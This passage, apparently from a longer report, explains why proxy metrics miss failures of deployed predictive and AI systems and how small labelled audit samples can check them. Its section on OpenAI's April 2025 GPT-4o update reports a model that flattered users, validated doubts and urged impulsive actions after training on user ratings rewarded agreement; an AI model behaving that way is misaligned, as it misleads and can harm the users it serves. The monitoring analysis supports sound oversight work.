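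The radiotherapy case is invented, and van Amsterdam and colleagues didn't measure how often real models cause this kind of harm. They simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect, and found that harm could occur with a stable or rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a related study, which found that using models to adjust care can undermine the assumptions the models learned in training.

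In a real case from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a hospital model was meant to identify heart-failure patients who were likely to return to hospital, so that staff could intervene early. Its AUC, a measure of discrimination, was above the usual threshold for acceptable performance. The oversight committee then asked how often the patients it flagged were really high-risk, and found a problem that the AUC had not revealed. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can rank patients fairly well and still raise many false alarms.

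### Why calibration before and after means nothing changed

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that something had changed. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% now survive, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.10. In the heart-attack example, where the model helped patients, the ECE rises more, from 0 to 0.125. An operator therefore can't tell from the size of a calibration error whether a model has done harm. The direction of the error is a better clue, but a new drug or a different mix of patients could also have caused the error.

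Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved anyone's treatment. Let m₀(x) be the share of patients of type x who have the outcome under the old treatment policy, and m₁(x) the share under the new one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration on the old data means that the model's forecast for type x equals m₀(x).
2. Calibration after deployment means that the same forecast equals m₁(x), so m₀(x) = m₁(x).
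3. Let t₀(x) and t₁(x) be 1 if the old or new policy treats type x and 0 if it doesn't. Let e(x) be the effect of treatment, meaning the share with the outcome if treated minus the share if untreated. Then m₁(x) − m₀(x) = (t₁(x) − t₀(x)) × e(x).
4. This product is zero only if type x gets the same treatment as before or if treatment makes no difference to it.

The theorem applies to a deliberately simple setting with two types of patient, such as those with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, and a binary treatment and outcome. The old policy treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and it treats one type but not the other. The mix of patients and the effect of treatment on each type stay the same.

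With more types of patient, gains and losses can cancel. Suppose two types, with 100 patients each, share a survival forecast of 40%. Withdrawing a treatment cuts the number of survivors in the first type from 50 to 30 and raises it in the second from 30 to 50. The model is calibrated before and after, since 80 of the 200 patients survive each time, even though some patients died because of the change and others survived because of it. If the forecasts and the mix of patients stay the same and calibration is perfect both times, the overall number of survivors must also stay the same.

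This is a problem for a hospital that installs a model to save lives and then monitors its calibration. Good calibration after deployment is reassuring for a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the rain, but it may mean that a model that guides treatment has achieved nothing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes instead. They think the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, because a before-and-after comparison would mix the model's effect with the effects of every other change in care.

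### Facebook's proactive rate

A moderation system's score can also be defined in a way that leaves out the system's errors. For years, Facebook published a "proactive rate" for hate speech, which its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines as the share of removed hate speech that the company found before a user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to more than 97% by October 2021. It is a ratio of two counts and is unrelated to calibration.

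Facebook employees estimated that the company removed far less than 97% of hate speech, though a reader could easily mistake the 97% figure for that share. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes an internal document that put the share of posted hate speech being deleted at less than 5% and called even this "an optimistic estimate". Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives estimates based on views instead of posts. Posts removed by automated systems accounted for an estimated 2% of all views of hate speech in 2019 and 3% to 5% in March 2021.

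Both figures can be right, because posts that nobody catches never enter the proactive rate. The rate can even rise because moderation has become worse. Fox Business reports that in about 2019, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful in the public statistics. An invented example with 10,000 hateful posts shows how:

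| | Found first by software and removed | Removed after a user's report | Proactive rate | Share of all hateful posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 485 | 485 | 50% | 9.7% |
| After the cut | 485 | 15 | 97% | 5% |

The software catches the same posts in both rows. Only the human part of the work has shrunk.

The public learned of the internal estimates because Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied tens of thousands of documents, which her lawyers used in complaints to the US financial regulator. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported the estimates alongside Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. That figure excludes hate speech the company doesn't find.

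Facebook objected to the comparison. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), the executive in charge, wrote that removals are the wrong measure because the company also shows doubtful posts to fewer people and stops recommending the accounts behind them. It removes posts automatically only when it is confident, since a lower threshold would delete more posts by people who describe or condemn hate speech. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and preferred prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. The company estimates prevalence by checking a sample of the content people see, according to remarks quoted in AdExchanger. Prevalence fell from 0.10% or 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.05% in Rosen's figures.

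The objection is partly fair, because a hateful post probably does less harm if 100 people see it instead of 10,000, although it still counts as not removed. But prevalence and the removal rate measure different things, so a low prevalence doesn't contradict the employees' estimates. Facebook could be removing very little hate speech even though hate speech made up only 5 in every 10,000 views. The company, now called Meta, still lists the proactive rate beside prevalence in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

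### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, one of OpenAI's measures may have rewarded a failure, whereas Facebook's rate left out the company's failures. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

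OpenAI wanted a model that was useful to people. As a proxy, it used sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, comparing the update with the existing version among a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. But OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release, and its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal it in enough detail. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their doubts and the good results, and it released the update.

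OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also uses these ratings in its A/B tests, so a model that learns to please people by agreeing with them can do well in both training and testing. Goodhart's law would predict that such a measure fails in this way.

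OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, from early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. It didn't publish a figure for how much more sycophantic the answers had become, so the size of the gap is unknown. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given straight after an answer can't reflect what later happens to a user who follows bad advice.

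The company said the release was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and block future releases over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good.

### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March and April 2026. Users complained that the quality of its work had dropped, but at first neither the company's evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

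| Change | In effect | What internal checks had found |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons less by default, to save time | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits |
| The product deletes old reasoning after an hour's pause, but a bug makes it go on deleting | 26 March to 10 April | Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug |
| An instruction tells the model to keep its texts very short | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

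The proxy failed in a different way each time. Evaluations of the first change correctly showed a small loss of quality, but Anthropic wrongly expected users to accept it in return for speed. The bug affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations on the instruction to write less, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models. This is the only published figure for the size of the loss from any of the three changes.

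Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints together looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic reversed all three changes and reset its customers' usage limits. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations whenever it edits the product's instructions, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

In a mostly harmless case, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this with faults that show up as a falling test score or an odd training metric. The ordinary metrics did not reveal the habit because none of them depended on how often a model mentions goblins. It showed up in the company's data after a safety researcher asked to include the two words in an analysis of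 the chatbot's verbal habits. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that the analysis found a 175% rise in mentions of "goblin" and a 52% rise in mentions of "gremlin". OpenAI attributes the habit to small incentives in training.

### A proxy that tracked the outcome better

The health-risk algorithm also provides an example of a better proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital data and changed only the label. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

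| Label used in training | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicted the outcome it was trained on, but all three predicted the others reasonably well. Someone who looked only at overall predictive quality could have defended any of them, but the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

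The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to try a label that combined health and cost. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell from 48,772 to 7,758, an 84% reduction. Sick patients who had received little care could now score high because of their illness, whereas the missing care had lowered their scores under the old label.

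Facebook's two measures differ in the same way. A hateful post that the company misses adds to prevalence when people see it, but doesn't change the proactive rate. A proxy can reveal a failure only if that failure makes the score worse. The shop's new refund policy left average confidence unchanged, and at OpenAI, agreeing with users too readily may even have improved the ratings. Operators can check in advance whether a proxy would reveal the failures they fear by working out how each one would change the score.

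Such reasoning covers only failures that someone has thought of, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought of goblins. Obermeyer and colleagues had health data to compare the combined label with, and they made the comparison separately for the two groups, so they could show that the label was better. An overall check would have favoured the old label too, because cost and illness are closely related among patients as a whole.

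The new label is still a proxy. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so people with poor access to care may have illnesses that no record shows. The 84% also describes only how well the scores matched illness in existing data. Finding out whether patients chosen this way became healthier would take the kind of randomised trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

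## How a small sample of correct answers checks the stand-in

The study of the health-risk algorithm used records for nearly 50,000 patients. Most operators can collect far fewer correct answers, but a few hundred are often enough to show that average confidence is badly wrong. To draw an audit sample, the operator picks live outputs at random and obtains the correct answer for each.

### How far a random sample goes

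If a share p of a system's outputs is correct and the sample contains n of them, a 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

either side of the share the operator measures. At an accuracy of 90%, this means:

| Margin of error | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 139 |
| 2 points | 865 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The size of the batch hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 139 labels give about the same margin for a million outputs as for 10,000. At three minutes per X-ray, a radiologist could check 139 in about seven hours, while checking all 10,000 from a week would take 500 hours.

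For the shop that changed its refund policy, 139 labels would have been more than enough to show that accuracy was below the 90% still given by methods that relied on old labels. About 104 of the sampled answers would have been right, an accuracy of 75% plus or minus 7 points. System B's average confidence was only 4.5 points too high, a gap that a sample can detect with a margin of error of 2 points but not 5.

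A sample with no errors also helps put an upper limit on the error rate. If a system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors.

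### Why calibration takes more labels

A calibration check has to divide the labels among bins, one for each confidence level. To measure the share of correct answers in a bin to within 5 percentage points, the operator needs about 139 labels if that share is near 90%, and 385 if it is near 50%. If only 2% of answers fall into a bin, the operator has to draw about 6,950 answers at random to get 139 from it. Checking each of five hospitals separately multiplies the total by five.

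*Expectation Consistency Loss* states that the number of labels needed to estimate a binned calibration error is proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins and ε is the acceptable error in the estimate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives a method that needs fewer labels to estimate the squared calibration error. Even in a well-calibrated system, chance creates a gap between confidence and the share correct in each bin. The method subtracts the average square of this chance gap, which is easy to estimate. The number of labels needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins, so a check with 100 bins takes about five times as many labels as one with four, instead of 25 times.

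Using fewer bins makes each one wider, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin, as they did for system C. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out the best compromise between wide and narrow bins. Even with that compromise, their bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels.

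### Correcting average confidence

A plain audit ignores the confidence scores of all the answers that nobody labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine those scores with the labels. To estimate accuracy, their method works as follows:

1. Average the confidence over the large unlabelled batch.
2. Score each answer in the audit sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract its confidence.
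3. Average these differences and add the result to the figure from step 1.

With s for confidence, y for the 1 or 0, N unlabelled answers and n labelled ones, the estimate is

(1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ)

and its variance is

Var(s) / N + Var(y − s) / n

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, half with 99% confidence and half with 90%, for an average of 94.5%. The operator labels another 450 answers from the same period. By chance, 200 of them have 99% confidence and 250 have 90%, for an average of 94%. Of the 450, 369 (82%) are right. Confidence is 12 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate of accuracy for the 10,000 answers is 94.5% − 12 points = 82.5%.

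If 20 of the 81 mistakes had 99% confidence, the variance of y − s is 0.143. The first part of the formula is negligible because N is large, so the variance of the estimate is about 0.143 / 450 = 0.00032. This gives a margin of 3.5 points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 79% and 86%.

The estimate is right on average, even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same mix of cases. When the labels come from an older batch, the same formula becomes the method called difference of confidences, which would have missed most of the Telegram model's loss of accuracy.

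### What the correction saves

In this example, using the confidence scores barely narrowed the margin of error, from 3.55 points with the 450 labels alone to 3.50 after the correction. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that explains why. When the unlabelled batch is large, the predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share of about R², the squared correlation between prediction and truth. Here R² is only about 0.03, because the system is right on 90% of its most confident answers and 76% of the rest. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels. Giving every answer the same confidence score would save none, so the saving depends on resolution.

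Another model's verdicts can be used instead of confidence. In an earlier example, an AI judge gave the less accurate of two assistants the higher score. By Chen and colleagues' formula, using its verdicts would reduce the number of labels needed by about 36% for the better assistant but only about 5% for the worse one, because the judge accepts most of the worse assistant's mistakes. For the worse assistant, the plain correction would require about 11% more labels than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this increase by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data, so poor predictions count for little.

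*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the correction on differences in quality between machine translation systems. They took six datasets with human scores, hid most of the scores and repeated each estimate 1,000 times, using 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 without. With a language model's scores alone, their 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the figure was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human scores alone. But in simulations with few labels, the standard significance test too often found differences that didn't exist, so they suggest a permutation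 test for small samples.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the correction in an alarm that runs continuously. At each step, their monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, for which another model supplies provisional labels. They made the cases gradually or suddenly harder and recorded when the alarm went off:

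| Monitored system | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with correction | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Language model answering questions | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

In the image test, a monitor without any labels never raised an alarm. The correction reduced the number of labels used by only 5%, but it cut the delay from 200 steps to 160. When Zhang and colleagues used the image classifier's own confidence instead of another model, the alarm came at step 760, compared with step 790 for labels alone. Their guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the provisional labels. But they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, and a stricter limit would slow the monitor.

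These tests all replayed existing data. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found that of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production and 45 gave no formal evaluation. Rao and colleagues still list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

### Choosing which cases to label

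An operator who uses a few labels only on low-confidence answers, where mistakes are most likely, will miss confident errors. After the shop's policy change, 100 of the 500 answers with 99% confidence were wrong, and so were 150 of the 500 with 90% confidence. An operator who checked only the less confident half would find that 70% of those answers were right. If they assumed that the other half was still 96% right, they would estimate an overall accuracy of 83% instead of 75%.

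Weighting removes this bias. The operator gives every case a known chance of selection, always above zero, and counts each labelled case as one divided by its chance. Suppose they label 10% of the more confident answers and 30% of the others, and each sample happens to match its group:

| Confidence | Labelled | Wrong | Weight | Estimated mistakes in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
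| 90% | 150 | 45 | 3.33 | 150 |

The estimate is 250 mistakes in 1,000 answers, which is correct. Without the weights, the operator would find 55 mistakes in 200 answers and put accuracy at 72.5%.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine weighting with the correction for confidence:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ sᵢ + (yᵢ − sᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ ]

N is the number of cases in the whole batch, πᵢ is the chance of labelling case i, and ξᵢ is 1 if the operator labels it and 0 if not. The estimate is most precise when πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the gap between yᵢ and sᵢ.

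Overconfidence can make such estimates very noisy. If a wrong answer has a 1% chance of selection, it counts as about 100 mistakes when the operator labels it and as almost none otherwise. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) saw this problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human labelling. They propose mixing the confidence-based chances with equal chances for every case, and giving the equal chances more weight when confidence predicts errors poorly. In their tests on surveys and texts, the mixture was essentially never less precise than plain random sampling, though the theoretical guarantee applies only to large samples.

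Choosing carefully which cases to label helps most when errors are rare. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, both at Amazon, divide the cases into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size and favour likely errors within it. One of their six datasets came from a proprietary system with an error rate of 0.44%, where a random sample of 500 would contain about two errors. On that dataset, 500 labels chosen by their method gave the same precision as about 3,160 random ones. On a credit dataset with an error rate of 19%, 500 labels gave the same precision as only about 710 random ones. Favouring likely errors without first forming groups sometimes did not help. On a breast cancer dataset, 50 labels chosen that way were as precise as about 46 random ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

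### Buying labels during training

Labels can also stabilise training on a model's own majority votes, which often collapses without them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, allow the training program to request correct answers for 20% of the problems. In each round, it works as follows:

1. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right. The program keeps the most reliable ones as labels.
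2. For the other problems, another classifier estimates how much the correct answer would change the rewards. The program requests labels where it expects the largest change.
3. The program leaves the remaining problems out of that round and uses the new labels to improve both classifiers.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on the DAPO maths problems. The average scores on six other sets of maths problems were:

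| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most divided votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% chosen by the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought no overall benefit, because wrong majority votes on the rest still misled the model. Training on the labelled fifth alone worked better. The classifiers closed 55% to 88% of the gap between no labels and full labelling, and the smallest model matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

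Wang and colleagues aim for the best version of the model from any point in training, and finding it requires more labels. The training labels can't also serve as an audit sample, because the program didn't pick them at random and the model has learned from them.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

When outcomes take a year, the bank can record each forecast when it makes it, then compare the forecasts for all of January's loans with their outcomes the following January. Suppose it expected 95% of those borrowers to repay and 92% did. If the average forecast for its newest loans is 94%, subtracting the same 3 points gives 91%. This assumes that the model overestimates repayment by as much now as it did a year ago. Missed payments in the first three months can give an earlier warning, if the bank has checked how well they predict default on older loans.

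To find out whether refused applicants would repay, the bank has to lend to a few of them at random. In the earlier example, the model refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, and its accuracy could have been anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. Suppose the bank lends to 30 of the 300 and 12 default. Each of the 30 represents ten refused applicants, so the model was right about an estimated 120 of the 300. Adding its 665 correct predictions among accepted applicants gives an estimated accuracy of 78.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

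The bank loses money on 12 defaults to learn this, and the defaults damage the borrowers' credit records. Smaller loans would limit the harm. Choosing only applicants just below the cut-off would also limit it, but the bank would then learn nothing about those further below.

Ethical limits are tighter in medicine. A hospital can't perform risky biopsies on patients with no sign of disease just to check a screening model, or withhold a treatment it knows works. A randomised trial is easier to defend while doctors are unsure whether the model helps, especially if patients consent and an independent committee can stop it early. Once the model is known to help, keeping patients away from it is harder to justify, even though their outcomes would show whether it still works. If the hospital can't install the model in every ward at once, it can choose the order at random and compare wards without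 delaying the roll-out.

### When the labels are unreliable

The system's output can influence the person labelling the case. In the NHS test, readers at one site agreed more and more with an AI that hadn't changed. In an audit, the labeller should therefore judge each case before seeing the system's answer. A hospital could hide the AI's finding on a few randomly chosen scans until the radiologist has written a report, as long as the finding still reaches the doctor in time to help the patient.

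Independent experts' mistakes can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose a model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an expert reports disease in 10% of healthy patients and misses it in 10% of ill ones. The expert will report disease in 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% of patients with a forecast of 20%, and in 74% of those with a forecast of 80%. Adjusting the model to match the expert would worsen its calibration.

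Labelling more cases doesn't help, because the same reader makes the same kinds of mistake. A majority vote of three such readers would reduce the 26% to about 22% if their errors were independent, but it would help less if they all misread the same ambiguous scans.

Hanada and Futami show how to reverse the distortion when the operator knows the reader's error rates. In the example, the correction gives (26% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 20%, the true share. The error rates are usually unknown, but the operator can infer them from the pattern of agreement between readers. Three readers are generally enough, and two can be if disease is more common among patients with high forecasts. The method assumes that the readers err independently and that their error rates don't vary with the model's forecast. Difficult scans can violate both assumptions. In experiments with partly artificial data, the corrected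 calibration error closely followed the one calculated from true labels.

Experts may also disagree because some questions, such as whether a reply to a customer was polite enough, have no single answer. The operator can then check whether the system's confidence matches the share of experts who approve. For example, about seven in ten experts should accept a reply to which the system assigned 70% confidence.

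Some tasks are too hard for reviewers to judge the answers reliably. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, but reviewers misjudge 5% of both its right and its wrong answers. They would measure an accuracy of 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 5% = 93.2%, and most of the answers they marked wrong would be right. The operator could pay for longer reviews of fewer cases, or use a check that is easier than the task, such as running a program on test inputs.

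Another option is to plant known errors among the answers. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and flag 6% of the ordinary answers, the true error rate is about 6% / 0.6 = 10%. This assumes that the reviewers raise no false alarms and that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Errors too subtle for any reviewer are also hard to plant, so the true rate may be higher.
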